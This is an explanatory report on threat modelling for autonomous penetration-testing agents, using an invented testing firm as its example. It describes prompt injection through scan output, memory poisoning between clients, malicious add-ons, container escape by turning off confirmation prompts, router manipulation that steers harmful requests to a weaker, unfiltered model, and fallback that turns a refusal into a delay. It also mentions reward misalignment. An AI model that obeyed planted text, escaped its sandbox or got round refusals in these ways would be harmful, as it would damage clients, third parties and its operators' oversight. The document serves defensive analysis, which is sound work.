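# Threat modelling for autonomous offensive-security systems that combine language models with security tools

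## What these systems are and what a threat model must answer

An offensive-security agent is software in which one or more language models choose and run security tools against a target. Companies use these agents to look for weaknesses in computer systems before criminals find them, work that until recently required human specialists using scanners and scripts. The same software can also attack a system whose owner never agreed to a test. An agent in service holds passwords, client data and working attack tools, so outsiders have good reason to break into it. A threat model is a structured account of what could go wrong with a system and what the people responsible for it will do about that.

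### Authorised testing and its stages

Penetration testing is the practice of attacking a system, with its owner's permission, to find the weaknesses that a real attacker would use. Al-Sinani and Mitchell, in *The Rise and Rise of LLM-powered PenTesting Systems*, trace it to the 1960s, when government and industry formed "tiger teams" to probe their own machines. A test usually has five stages. In reconnaissance, testers collect information about the target, such as its addresses and software. In scanning, they probe those addresses to learn which services answer and in which versions. In exploitation, they use a weakness to get in. In post-exploitation, they gain higher privileges and move to neighbouring machines to show the client how far an intruder could get. In reporting, they rank what they found and recommend repairs.

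NIST SP 800-115, a US government standard, divides a penetration test into four phases, while the Penetration Testing Execution Standard uses seven, one of which is threat modelling. Both start with an agreement on scope.

Scope means the systems, methods and times for which the owner has authorised testing. It separates a test from a crime, because the commands are the same in both. Scanning one address may be legitimate, while scanning the next, which belongs to another customer of the same hosting company, is an intrusion. Scope can also rule out methods, such as any that might take a hospital's booking system offline, or limit the work to certain nights. A human tester who finds a link from the client's network to a supplier's server can stop and phone someone. For an agent, scope exists only as text in a model's instructions or as a rule that other software enforces, and the two provide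 very different levels of assurance.

The reason to automate security testing is that it takes many hours and the field is short of workers. Al-Sinani and Mitchell cite studies in which professional testers spend around 80 hours on one engagement, and estimates of 4.7 to 4.8 million unfilled cybersecurity jobs worldwide. Earlier attempts at automation relied on attack graphs, which map the possible routes through a network, or on mathematical planning models. These needed extensive knowledge of the target in advance and produced static plans that worked poorly when the target changed. Language models reduce these problems because they can read a tool's output, revise the plan and write the next command.

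### One task, from goal to next decision

An invented firm serves as the running example. It carries out 200 authorised tests a year for paying clients. At 80 hours each, that is 16,000 hours of human work, or about nine full-time testers, and the firm has bought an offensive-security agent to do much of it. Its system has these parts:

| Part | Job at the example firm |
|---|---|
| Web control panel | Staff enter the goal and scope here, watch progress and collect the report |
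| Orchestrator | Runs the models, keeps memory and credentials, issues tool calls |
| Router | Decides which model receives each task |
| Planning model | Chooses the next step; an outside provider hosts it |
| Reading model | Condenses scan output; costs less per word than the planning model |
| Exploit model | Handles exploit tasks; an open-weight model on the firm's own machines |
| Worker | Runs the scanner and the exploit framework, and sends traffic to the target |
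| Shared memory | Stores notes from the current test and from earlier ones |

The layout is typical. In *Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team*, Pasquini, Bazyli and colleagues (2026) examined 12 popular open-source agents and described them all in terms of an orchestrator, a worker and a front-end. The router appears separately here because the firm uses three models and needs to know what information each one receives.

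Suppose a client hires a firm to test its customer portal over one week. A member of the firm's staff enters the goal, the portal's addresses and the dates in the control panel. The firm is the operator, the person or organisation running the system. The orchestrator then assembles the context, which is the text a model will read: standing instructions, the goal, the scope and any notes from memory that seem relevant. The model has only this context and what it learned in training to work from.

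The router sends the planning task to the hosted model, which returns a tool call, a structured request to run a program or use a service. Here the request is for a scan of the portal's addresses. The model only produces text containing a tool's name and some settings, which the orchestrator turns into an executable command and passes to the worker. In most of the systems that Pasquini and colleagues studied, the worker is a container, a walled-off environment on the operator's own computer, with a Linux system full of security tools inside. The worker runs the scanner, which sends traffic to the portal and receives the portal's responses. The worker is typically the only part of the system in direct contact with the target.

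The output that comes back from a scan can run to thousands of lines, so the router sends it to the reading model, which writes a short summary. The orchestrator adds the summary to the context, and the planning model chooses the next step, such as having the exploit model check an outdated service. The cycle repeats until the agent reaches the goal, the budget runs out or somebody stops it.

The step that returns tool output to the model deserves the closest look, because whoever controls the target wrote part of that output. Page titles, error messages and the greeting lines of network services all arrive as text, and a language model receives instructions and data in a single stream with no dependable internal barrier between them. Prompt injection occurs when a model wrongly treats text in the material it reads as an instruction. Unlike an office assistant, which could in principle avoid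 reading messages from strangers, an offensive-security agent has to read output from the system it is attacking, so its designers must plan for hostile input from the start.

Text also enters the context through memory, retrieval and plugins. Memory is whatever the orchestrator stores and later shows to a model again. Of the 12 agents in Pasquini and colleagues' comparison, 11 have memory and nine keep it between sessions. At the example firm, a note made during one client's test in March can therefore turn up in another client's test in June, which helps if the note records a sound technique but does harm if it is wrong or confidential. In retrieval, the orchestrator searches stored documents, such as old reports or vulnerability descriptions, and pastes the results into the context. Plugins are outside components that give the models extra tools or data, often through the Model Context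 Protocol, a common interface for connecting models to other software. Only one of the 12 agents, RedAmon, has a step for a person to approve actions, and that step is optional.

### One agent or several

Designers can give the whole job to one agent or divide it among several. An agent in this narrower sense is a role with its own instructions and context, so several agents may run on a single model. *Toward Secure AI-Powered Penetration Testing Agents* (T Y and Nath, 2026) classes HackingBuddyGPT as a single-agent system. The tool connects one model to a remote command line, without lasting memory or retrieval, and the model reads the last result and issues the next command. VulnBot has separate planner and executor agents that share one description of the task. CAI is larger still, with several specialised agents, a wide choice of underlying models and support for plugins. Multi-agent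 designs are now the norm, at least among popular open-source tools. Pasquini and colleagues compared 12 of these tools and found that nine were multi-agent.

T Y and Nath credit multi-agent designs with better handling of long tasks, but they report that AutoPentester, which has a supervisor agent and several subordinate ones, still completes a limited share of its subtasks because it keeps failing to identify the right strategy. Splitting work among agents also makes the record of a decision harder to follow. With a single agent, an investigator can read one context from top to bottom. At the example firm, the planning model receives only the reading model's summary of the scan, so a mistake in the summary, or an instruction that the target's controller inserted into the scan, can reach the planning model as if it were one of the reading model's findings.

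A system's name doesn't reliably indicate its design. T Y and Nath describe PentestGPT as human-supervised, with a person validating each action before it runs. Pasquini and colleagues list it among fully autonomous systems, with no human approval step. The two groups probably looked at different versions, since Pasquini and colleagues describe a PentestGPT built on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Buyers and assessors should record the version and settings they are examining and be wary of conclusions about earlier releases.

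### What current models can do

The most recent public measurement is the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December. The institute is the UK government body that tests advanced AI models. Zero Energy is its hardest cyber range, a simulated network that a model must break into without human help. It imitates the IT network of a company doing sensitive commercial research, has stronger security controls than the institute's earlier ranges, and contains no deliberate way in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra made 12 attempts and succeeded each time. The earlier GPT-6 Astra completed 11 runs and also succeeded in every one, while GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, never did.

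GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 in model usage, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). If a client's test cost the same, the example firm would spend $33,600 on models for its year of 200 tests. Real engagements vary far too much for that figure to serve as a budget, but it indicates that money will seldom limit how many attacks an operator can launch, with or without permission.

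The test conditions limit what the result can show. The institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards, the training and filters that make a publicly available model refuse or limit help with hacking. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists several more conditions. Automated security controls were running, but no security team was watching or responding. The network had no cloud systems, real users or internet access. A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than the institute had intended, although they had no login credentials. The result is therefore much better evidence about moving through a network from a foothold than about breaking in from outside. It is still directly relevant to a testing firm, because many clients commission tests that assume an intruder has already got in.

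It is unclear how well these models can evade detection. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports tests by Irregular, a company that evaluates AI models for security risks. The model averaged 100% on individual challenges both in network attack and in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, but 52% on evasion, about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%. Irregular also saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. This seems at odds with the institute's view that its results support OpenAI's "Critical" cybersecurity rating for both Astra models. Under OpenAI's definition, one way for a model to reach that rating is to devise and carry out novel end-to-end attacks on hardened targets, given only a high-level goal. The two evaluators may mean different things by "hardened". A cautious operator would assume that these models can defeat a well-configured network that nobody is monitoring, and would treat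 their performance against alert defenders as unknown.

The example firm's models will mostly do less than this. Its hosted planning model has safeguards on, which is one reason the firm gives exploit tasks to an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run. *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, published by The Decoder, reports the AI Security Institute's estimate that open-weight models trail closed models on cyber tasks by four to seven months, down from six to ten. If that lag held, an open-weight equal of GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, would appear between March and June 2027. The institute warns against such projections, because its comparison does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the most recent jumps. Still, the firm should expect its exploit model's abilities to change while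 any threat model it writes is still in use.

### Why a model's choices are harder to analyse than a script

A reviewer can read the code of a scripted scanner and work out which kinds of request it will send. Older planning tools could be reviewed in the same way. T Y and Nath give the example of Cauldron, which combined scanner output with a map of the network and a database of known exploits to work out likely attack paths. Its rules were written down, so a reviewer could check them for errors.

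An agent has no such list. Its next command depends on everything in the context, including whatever the target has just sent back, and on the randomness with which language models usually generate text. In Zero Energy, for example, GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes, about a third of its median time against the same network. An inventory of installed tools does not show everything an agent can do either, because the Astra models built or repaired tools of their own during the runs. Even with a fixed toolkit, ten plausible actions at each of 20 steps make 10²⁰ possible sequences, which is too many to review.

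The wording of a command is a poor guide to whether it is allowed, because an authorised command and an unauthorised one can be almost identical. T Y and Nath call this problem "policy proximity". Two scans may differ by a single digit in an address, which puts one target inside the agreed scope and the other outside it. A filter that judges whether text looks malicious has almost no basis for telling them apart, since both commands are attacks. Ordinary software can tell them apart every time by comparing the address with the agreed list, provided it checks the address that the traffic really goes to.

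For these reasons, Pasquini and colleagues don't try to predict the model's behaviour. They assume it will act arbitrarily and maliciously, and ask how much damage the rest of the system would let it do. They argue that a system that stays contained under deliberate manipulation will also stay contained when the model errs by itself. This argument is persuasive for harm outside the authorised scope but weaker for harm within it. If the client has authorised exploitation of a database server, restricting the worker's network access won't stop the agent from wiping the database, because the traffic is going to a permitted target. An analyst has to ask separately which permitted actions the client could not undo.

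### The four questions

Most current threat modelling is based on four questions. Adam Shostack introduced them in the book *Threat Modeling: Designing for Security*, according to Tufts University. The early wording, in Packt's *How To Use This Book*, began with "What are you building?" In the shorter current version, which Shostack (2024) gives in *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, the first question is "What are we working on?" and the last is "Did we do a good job?" The two in between ask what can go wrong and how the team will respond. The newer first question better suits a buyer such as the example firm, which built none of its models and little of its other software but has to answer for all of them.

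The firm can start describing what it is working on with the table of parts above. It should also record which version of each model it uses, what input each model receives, where credentials are stored, and whether each limit on scope is only stated in a prompt or is enforced by software.

A threat model must consider that the system may malfunction, that whoever controls a target may attack the system, and that someone with no permission to test anything may use it. Such unauthorised use is already happening with tools of this type. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, some of them run on software designed for authorised testing.

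The firm's response to each threat should specify a control point, which is a place where a person or a program can block, limit, approve or record an action. A network filter outside the worker that drops traffic to any address not on the client's list is a control point, but an instruction telling the model to stay in scope is not.

The final question is worded slightly differently in the Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, a statement by practitioners and researchers: "Did we do a good enough job?" The word "enough" means the firm must choose a standard, which has to be statistical because the agents' behaviour varies from run to run. Suppose the firm tries to provoke a scope violation in 12 trial runs and sees none. At the usual 95% confidence level, the true rate could still be as high as 22%, or 44 of the firm's 200 tests a year. Lowering that upper limit to 1%,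 or two tests a year, would take about 300 clean runs, and the estimate would hold only if the trials resembled the clients' networks and the models stayed the same.

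## Listing what can be harmed, who could cause it and where trust changes

The example firm already has a table of the parts in its system. Next it lists what could be harmed and who would bear the loss, then who or what could cause that harm. It can then trace data between the parts, mark where trust changes, examine those places with a threat-modelling method, and write one entry for each threat. An analyst who starts with attack techniques instead of listing assets can easily write pages about the software and overlook harm to outsiders, such as a neighbouring company whose server the agent scans by mistake.

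### Assets and the people who bear the loss

| Asset | Example of harm | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Client systems and data | An exploit crashes the customer portal or wipes its database | The client and its customers, then the firm if the client claims compensation |
| Findings | A stranger reads a list of weaknesses that the client has yet to repair | The client |
| Credentials | A thief logs in with a client's password or runs up charges on the firm's model account | The client or the firm, depending on whose credentials they are |
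| The operator's machines | An attacker takes over the computer that runs the orchestrator | The firm, and every client whose data is on it |
| Third parties' systems | The agent attacks a server that another company owns | A company that never agreed to the test |
| The offensive capability | Someone points the agent at victims of their own choosing | Those victims, and the firm, whose addresses appear in the victims' logs |

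The firm decides how much to spend on protection, but in several of these rows someone else bears most of the loss. An out-of-scope scan, for example, can harm a third party that signed no contract and gets no report. If the firm ranks threats by its own losses, such a scan will be near the bottom of the list, so the firm should record harm to others separately.

Recent findings are the most dangerous to leak because clients may not have repaired the weaknesses yet, so deleting old reports does little to reduce the risk. If repairs take 90 days on average, a firm that runs 200 tests a year holds details of unrepaired weaknesses from about 49 tests at any moment. An intruder at the firm could therefore learn about dozens of networks, compared with one for an intruder at a single client.

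The offensive capability is an unusual asset because a thief can use it without the firm losing it or noticing the theft. Pasquini and colleagues treat capturing it as an attacker's goal in its own right. Their attacker keeps control across sessions and can send traffic to any target, either to harm the operator indirectly or to make money from the operator's resources. They also list keys to model services and information about other sessions as secrets worth stealing.

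### Six sources of harm

The firm should describe each source of harm by what it controls, since that determines where the trouble enters the system.

A hostile target is a system under test whose controller tries to deceive or compromise the agent. Even a paying client's portal could be one, because an intruder may already be inside it, its ordinary users may be able to post text on it, or a criminal may have ordered the test purely to attack the tester. Pasquini and colleagues assumed an attacker who controlled only the target and did not know which agent the operator was running.

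A malicious operator runs the system against targets without permission. This is usually a stranger with their own copy of the software. The example firm can do nothing about them, but the software's developer and the model providers can, so their threat models should cover malicious operators in much more detail than the firm's does. The firm also faces a similar threat from customers who order a test of a system that belongs to somebody else.

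Suppliers provide the hosted model, the open-weight model, the plugins and the tools inside the worker, and an attacker may compromise any of them. The US research organisation MITRE (2026) investigated four security cases involving OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent that carries out tasks across its users' systems. In one, researchers published an add-on with a hidden malicious prompt on a public registry as a proof of concept. The add-on could run any code on a user's system, and MITRE reports more than 4,000 downloads within an hour. The researchers had exploited flaws in an interface to make the add-on look trustworthy, so popularity on a registry is poor evidence of safety.

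An insider already has a valid login. At the example firm, a staff member could add a former employer's address to a client's scope, and the attack would then pass every automatic check against the scope list.

An outsider who takes over the control panel gets much the same power. In another of the OpenClaw cases, a researcher found hundreds of control interfaces open to the internet, read stored credentials for connected applications, and gained full control of the container by typing requests into the chat window. Since June, MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, has also included the theft of the cookie that keeps a user logged in. An attacker who copies it can open an agent's control panel as that user, and may get past multi-factor authentication because the user has already completed it. The OpenClaw case doesn't show how common exposed panels are among testing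 tools, but exposing a testing tool's panel would do more damage because it would also give the attacker working exploits.

Harm can also come from a model that errs or breaks a rule while nobody is attacking it. A threat-modelling form that requires an attacker's name cannot record this kind of harm. Pasquini and colleagues name hallucination, planning errors and reward misalignment, in which a model pursues what its training rewarded even when the operator wants something else. For example, the planning model might follow a link from the client's portal to a supplier's server because a weakness there would look like progress.

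### The example firm's data flows

A trust boundary is where data or commands pass between parts of a system that deserve different levels of trust. The table follows the data through one test of the client's portal.

| Flow | What passes | Where trust changes |
|---|---|---|
| Staff to control panel to orchestrator | Goal, scope and dates | Between a person's login and a system able to attack |
| Orchestrator to hosted planning model | Context, including the client's addresses and findings | Between the firm and an outside provider |
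| Models to orchestrator | Tool calls | Between generated text and commands that run |
| Orchestrator to worker | Commands, with any client passwords they need | Between the firm's own software and the part in contact with the target |
| Worker to portal | Scans and exploits | Between the firm and the client, or a third party if the address is wrong |
| Portal to worker to reading model | Scan output | Between text a stranger may have written and text the models act on |
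| Reading model to planning model | Summary of the scan | Between a model that has read hostile text and one that chooses actions |
| Orchestrator to shared memory and back | Notes | Between one client's test and another's |
| Suppliers to orchestrator, worker and exploit model | Updates, plugins and model files | Between outsiders' code and the firm's |
| Worker to operator's machine | Reports and other files | Between the container and the computer it runs on |

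The router sits on several of these flows, and its choice of model decides whether a client's data leaves the firm.

An analyst can easily overlook the boundary between clients in shared memory, because the same database lies on both sides of it. The worker's container can't be fully sealed off from the operator's machine, because reports have to get out, but it looks sealed, so that boundary is easy to take for granted. MITRE's definition of *Escape to Host* covers an attacker who breaks out of a container to reach the underlying computer and perhaps the other containers on it. One route is to change the agent's configuration so that it no longer asks a user to confirm actions. If the example firm runs its worker, orchestrator and exploit model on one computer, an escape from the worker puts all three within reach.

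Beside each boundary, the firm should name the program or person that checks the data there. Many of these entries will probably be blank in a first draft.

### A published scheme of boundaries and tiers

T Y and Nath propose three trust boundaries. The model boundary separates the language model from the agent software around it, and an attacker crosses it by corrupting training data or a model update. The context boundary separates trusted instructions from everything that arrives while the system runs, such as user prompts, the target's responses, retrieved documents and memory. The execution boundary separates generated text from actions, and tool calls, plugins and messages between agents cross it. At the example firm, a tampered file for the exploit model would cross the model boundary, an error message from the portal would cross the context boundary, and a request for a scan would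 cross the execution boundary.

The scheme also has six categories of attack, A to F, and three tiers of adversary, which differ in what the attacker can change.

| Tier | What the attacker can change | Attack categories |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Model level | Training data, preference data, add-on model weights | A: pre-training; B: fine-tuning and alignment |
| 2. Runtime context | Prompts, target responses, retrieved documents, memory | C: inference-time; D: memory and knowledge |
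| 3. Agent architecture | Messages between agents, tool definitions, plugins, tool outputs | E: multi-agent coordination; F: tools and execution |

T Y and Nath consider Tier 2 the most realistic for agents in service, because the target is an untrusted source of information. Consistent with that view, they rate 15 of 20 published frameworks as highly exposed to inference-time attacks, which work through the text a model reads during use, and none as having low exposure. They based the ratings on descriptions of each design, without attacking any of the frameworks, and the ratings are not entirely consistent. They say exposure to training-stage attacks depends mostly on the underlying model, yet for pre-training attacks they rate AutoAttacker medium and HackingBuddyGPT low, although they list GPT-4 as the base model for both. Although the ratings aren't measurements, they can help a buyer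 decide what to ask a vendor.

The tiers cover only some of the six sources of harm. Hostile targets fall in Tier 2, and compromised suppliers in Tier 1 or Tier 3. No tier covers a malicious operator or a model that fails without an adversary, because every tier describes somebody attacking the agent. The tiers include insiders only in the model's development, which leaves out the firm's own staff. T Y and Nath also exclude operating-system compromise outside the agent's execution environment. This excludes the operator's machine, even though Pasquini and colleagues reached it in 10 of the 12 agents they tested.

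T Y and Nath are inconsistent about where inference-time attacks belong. The overview of their taxonomy puts these attacks at the model boundary, together with training-stage attacks, but their boundary definitions, detailed description of the attacks and account of defences put them at the context boundary. The choice affects who has to act. If planted text in the portal's reply is a model-boundary problem, the firm must wait for its model provider to fix it, but if it is a context-boundary problem, the firm can add a control to its own orchestrator. The context boundary fits better because these attacks leave the model's parameters unchanged.

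Messages between agents are similarly hard to classify. T Y and Nath assign them to the execution boundary, but when the planning model receives the reading model's summary, text has entered its context and nothing has run yet. The three boundaries are useful labels for the firm's flows, as long as the firm keeps its own list of sources and marks the edge of the operator's machine separately.

### Five methods applied to one flow

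The flow of scan output from the client's portal to the models and shared memory is a good test of threat-modelling methods. Someone could plant a prompt injection in the portal's reply, or the model reading the output could leave a vulnerable service out of its summary even if nobody interferes.

STRIDE is the oldest of the checklists here. Huang (2025), in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, credits it to Microsoft and lists its six categories: spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. An analyst checks every flow for each one. Text planted in a web page that passes for the firm's instructions is spoofing. If it leads to a tool call, it is also elevation of privilege, because the page can now run commands. Analysts can find more mundane problems the same way. The client's data reaches an outside provider, an enormous reply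 could use up the model budget, and nobody can later show why the agent acted as it did unless the firm keeps the raw output with the summary.

STRIDE suits a first pass over every flow, especially by engineers who know the software well but have little experience with AI. Huang, arguing for a rival framework called MAESTRO, says STRIDE is too narrow to cover attacks on machine learning and handles autonomous behaviour poorly. STRIDE handles planted text better than this suggests, but the criticism does hold for the omitted service, which fits none of the six categories because nobody has faked, altered or stolen anything.

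To build an attack tree, the analyst writes the attacker's goal at the top and works backwards to the steps that would achieve it, marking whether the attacker needs all of them or any one. For example, the goal might be "a reply from one client's portal distorts another client's test". On one branch, the planted text must survive the summary, and the orchestrator must store the summary in shared memory and later retrieve it for the other client. Preventing any one of these steps blocks the branch. On another branch, the attacker takes over the worker and writes to memory directly, so a filter on summaries would not stop this attack.

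A category checklist can miss a branch like that second one. But a tree covers only the goals somebody thought to write down, and a tree of attackers' goals leaves out the omitted service unless the analyst adds accidents. Trees take time to draw, so the firm should use them only for its few worst outcomes, to check that its controls cover every route.

MITRE's ATLAS helps an analyst identify an attack precisely and see how well established it is. A misleading line in a scan summary might come from a website that the attacker controls, which MITRE may class as drive-by compromise. It might also come from a trusted source that an attacker has altered (tool data poisoning), or from a scanner that falsifies its results (tool poisoning). The planning model receives the same line in each case, but the firm would have to distrust the website, clean up the trusted source or replace the scanner,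 respectively. ATLAS also grades each technique's maturity as Feasible, Demonstrated or Realized, where Realized means that real attackers have used it. Tool data poisoning is only Feasible, while stealing data through an agent's own tool calls is Realized.

ATLAS groups its techniques under 16 tactics, and MITRE describes each one in terms of what an adversary is doing, so the reading model's accidental omission is hard to place there. ATLAS is also the wrong catalogue for most of what a malicious operator does, because the victims are ordinary networks, which MITRE's older ATT&CK catalogue covers better. The October version of ATT&CK for company networks has 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026). ATLAS is most useful once the firm has a list of threats and wants shared names for them, evidence about them, or ideas for tests. MITRE now releases ATLAS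 monthly (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026, *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*), so the firm should note which version it used.

*Agentic AI* (2025), from the non-profit software security foundation OWASP, is a checklist of 17 threats to agents in general, with suggested mitigations for each. It deliberately follows no specific methodology and recommends that readers adopt one that suits their organisation. On the scan-output flow, the planted text matches "intent breaking and goal manipulation", and it becomes "memory poisoning" once the orchestrator stores the summary. The omitted service finally has a plausible category too, "cascading hallucination", in which an inaccurate statement gains weight as it passes through memory and between agents.

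OWASP is inconsistent, though, about whether such threats need an attacker. Its list describes cascading hallucinations as attacks, but its introduction to the threats describes the agent producing the error on its own. The entry for misaligned and deceptive behaviour refers to strategies that develop "without direct malicious input", but the longer description later in the document opens with attackers exploiting prompt injection. It therefore makes sense to consider each threat both with and without an attacker. The operator is not the wrongdoer in any of the 17 entries, so a developer who relied on the list alone would overlook misuse of the product. The list works well for a buyer who can't inspect the source code and needs questions to ask the vendor.

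Huang's MAESTRO framework divides an agent system into seven layers and lists typical threats for each, 50 in all. The analyst then looks for attacks that cross from one layer to another, assesses likelihood and impact, plans mitigations and monitors the result. In this flow, the two models belong to the foundation-model layer, the orchestrator to agent frameworks, shared memory to data operations, and the worker to infrastructure. The firm's flow table left out the copy of the scan output in the logs, but examining the evaluation and observability layer reveals it. If the scan captured a client's password, anyone with access to the monitoring dashboard might be able to read it.

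In MAESTRO, the planted text is a cross-layer threat when it travels from the worker into stored data and on to the models. None of the 50 entries obviously covers the omitted service, although Huang gives the unpredictability of agents as one reason for creating the framework. Other entries, such as manipulation of agent marketplaces and pricing, have little to do with a testing firm. MAESTRO is worth the effort for a large multi-agent system in which different teams own different layers.

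Anyone who uses MAESTRO should record the version, because the label "Layer 4 threat" is ambiguous without it. In Huang's original seven-layer version, Layer 4 is deployment and infrastructure. The Cloud Security Alliance's *MAESTRO v2* (2026), released in June for open peer review, has ten layers, and the alliance's companion paper, *AI Agents* (2026), places Layer 4 within a domain called "Agency, Environment, and Execution".

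A firm the size of the example could reasonably use STRIDE on all ten flows, then check the OWASP list for agent-specific threats, and draw attack trees for two or three outcomes it could not survive. It can add ATLAS names when it records evidence. For malicious operators and unprovoked failures, it should rely on its own list of threat sources, because these methods cover them poorly or only incidentally.

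### A template for one threat entry

Each entry should describe a single route from a source to a harm. The example below comes from the scan-output flow and the firm's habit of keeping notes between tests.

| Field | What to write | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Who or what starts the harm; "model error" is a valid answer | An intruder who controls one client's portal |
| Path | The flows and boundaries, in order | Portal to worker, reading model and shared memory; months later, from memory to the planning model in another client's test |
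| Precondition | What must be true for the path to work | All clients' notes share one memory, and no note records its origin |
| Harm | The asset, the damage and who bears the loss | The agent skips a vulnerable service, and the second client relies on a false report |
| Control point | Where the check takes place and what it does | The orchestrator labels each note with its client and source, and loads only the current client's notes |
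| Evidence | What supports the entry, with its date, version and grade | MITRE, February 2026: Demonstrated on a general-purpose agent; the firm has yet to test its own system |

The precondition is often the easiest thing to check, and if it is false the firm can close the entry. In the OpenClaw investigation, MITRE found that the agent stored web pages, user commands and add-on output identically, with no trust levels or expiry dates. The example firm can check its own database for the same flaw in an afternoon. The drawback of the control in the table is that sound lessons from one client's test will no longer help with the next unless a person reviews a note and releases it for general use.

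The evidence field should keep results from the firm's own system apart from results from other systems. The firm can keep an entry without evidence in the threat model if it records in the field that there is none. It can estimate likelihood and rank the entries later.

If the source changes, the control usually has to change too. Suppose the reading model mistakenly omits the vulnerable service from its summary during the second client's own test. The harm is the same, but labelling notes by client won't prevent it, because the faulty summary has the correct label. The firm would need a different control, such as a program that compares the services in the raw scan with those in the summary and stops the test if one is missing. This error is a separate entry, with "model error" as its source.

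## Threats from using several models and outside components

At the example firm, the router's choice of model affects which safeguards apply, which companies see the client's data, and whether the firm's earlier test results still hold for the system it is running.

### Why one system uses several models

Cost is the most common reason for using several models. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a survey of the source code of coding agents, found that agents with several models mostly send mechanical work to cheap ones and keep expensive ones for reasoning. Only one component in the collection used a separate model for safety. Suppose each of the firm's tests produces five million tokens, or word fragments, of scan output. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* gives an input price of $10 per million tokens for Fable 5, so reading the output of one test would cost $50. A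 model at a tenth of that price would save the firm $9,000 over 200 tests.

Models also differ in skill. Ethiack's *Strategy is Key*, a testing vendor's account of its own trials, distinguishes models that plan well from models that are good at reconnaissance and exploitation. *Calibrated Decision Models for Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (2026) proposes that NeuroSploit, a testing tool that supports 18 model providers, use a small model to pick the most promising large model for each class of vulnerability. XBOW, a company that sells automated penetration testing, switches between two models at random within a conversation so that each can contribute ideas the other lacks.

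Operators also want a spare model in case a provider has an outage or limits their traffic. Finally, models differ in what they refuse, even when they come from the same company. Anthropic includes safety filters that can decline a request in Claude Fable 5 but not in Claude Mythos 5. An operator whose legitimate work keeps triggering such filters has a motive to add a model without them.

### How a router chooses

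The simplest router, like the example firm's, follows fixed rules that assign each type of task to one model, whatever the text contains.

Other routers use a classifier, a program that reads the request and estimates which model suits it. A common type estimates the probability that the stronger model would give a better answer, then uses that model if the probability reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 0.25, a request that scores 0.30 goes to the stronger, more expensive model. Raising the threshold saves money by sending more requests to the cheaper model.

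A router can also fall back, sending the request to another model after the first one fails. The failure may be a network error, a request that is too long or a refusal, and many products let operators handle all of these the same way.

Many operators reach their models through a gateway, a service that connects one system to many providers. According to *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026), the gateway usually checks the customer's credential, selects an account with a provider, attaches that account's key, forwards the request and relays the answer. Researchers often call gateways "API routers", although some only relay requests to the model the customer chose.

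### The most dangerous task can go to the least protected model

If a firm chooses models by how rarely they refuse requests, its riskiest requests will increasingly go to the model that refuses least. The example firm has done this on purpose by giving exploit tasks to an open-weight model with no provider filtering. An attacker who manipulates the router can produce the same result without anyone at the firm choosing it.

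*Rerouting LLM Routers* (Shafran, Schuster and colleagues, 2025) showed that adding certain strings of text to any request could make open-source and commercial routers choose the stronger model. The answers were as good as before, so an operator might notice only the larger bill. *RerouteGuard* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested manipulation towards both the stronger and the weaker model on four open-source routers. Each router chose between GPT-4o and the weaker Mixtral-8x7B, and the researchers set the thresholds so that half of the normal requests went to each.

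For the safety test they used 50 harmful questions in five forms, 250 prompts in all. GPT-4o alone gave harmful answers to 10.4% of them and Mixtral to 76%. On the most vulnerable router, manipulation raised the share of requests going to Mixtral from 50% to 96.2%, and the share of harmful answers from 42.8% to 73.4%. A weighted average predicts almost exactly that result:

0.962 × 76% + 0.038 × 10.4% ≈ 73.5%

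The attack therefore only changed how often each model answered, without making either one less safe, so the rate of harmful answers could rise no higher than the weaker model's own failure rate. On the other three routers, the most effective attack raised the rate of harmful answers by 7 to 14 percentage points, and some attacks had no effect or slightly reduced it.

These percentages come from old models answering chat questions, so they don't transfer to a testing agent, but the design flaw could. If a classifier reads scan output to decide where to send it, whoever controls the target can write text that influences the decision. Zhang and colleagues propose a detector that caught more than 99% of the known attacks and wrongly flagged fewer than 2.5% of normal requests on average. In a test with 1,000 routed requests, that could still mean about 25 false alarms, and the result is little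 evidence of how well the detector would catch attacks designed to beat it.

The example firm can avoid most of the problem with a fixed rule that sensitive tasks go only to models it has approved for them. The orchestrator should categorize each task by type of work, such as "exploit" or "handle credentials", without using text from the target. Approval should name a model and version, since two models from one provider can have different safeguards. The firm should also consider how often each model breaks rules, which varies widely.

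The rule gives up some savings and some skill, and work has to wait when an approved model is unavailable. It also doesn't add safeguards to a model that lacks them. If the only model able to do exploit work has no filters, approving it means relying more on the network filter and human approval.

### Fallback can turn a refusal into a delay

A model's refusal may be a mistake, but it may also be the only sign that a task has gone wrong. With automatic fallback, the system sends the same request to another model and continues, and the only visible effect may be a delay of a few seconds.

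The products differ in how freely they let another model answer a refused request. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes a feature that is triggered only by a safety filter's decision. The fallback must be another Claude model on a permitted list, and the response names the model that answered. Anthropic sets safeguards according to each model's capability, so it may reasonably let a less capable model answer what a stronger one declined. It also warns that harmless security work can trigger the "cyber" category.

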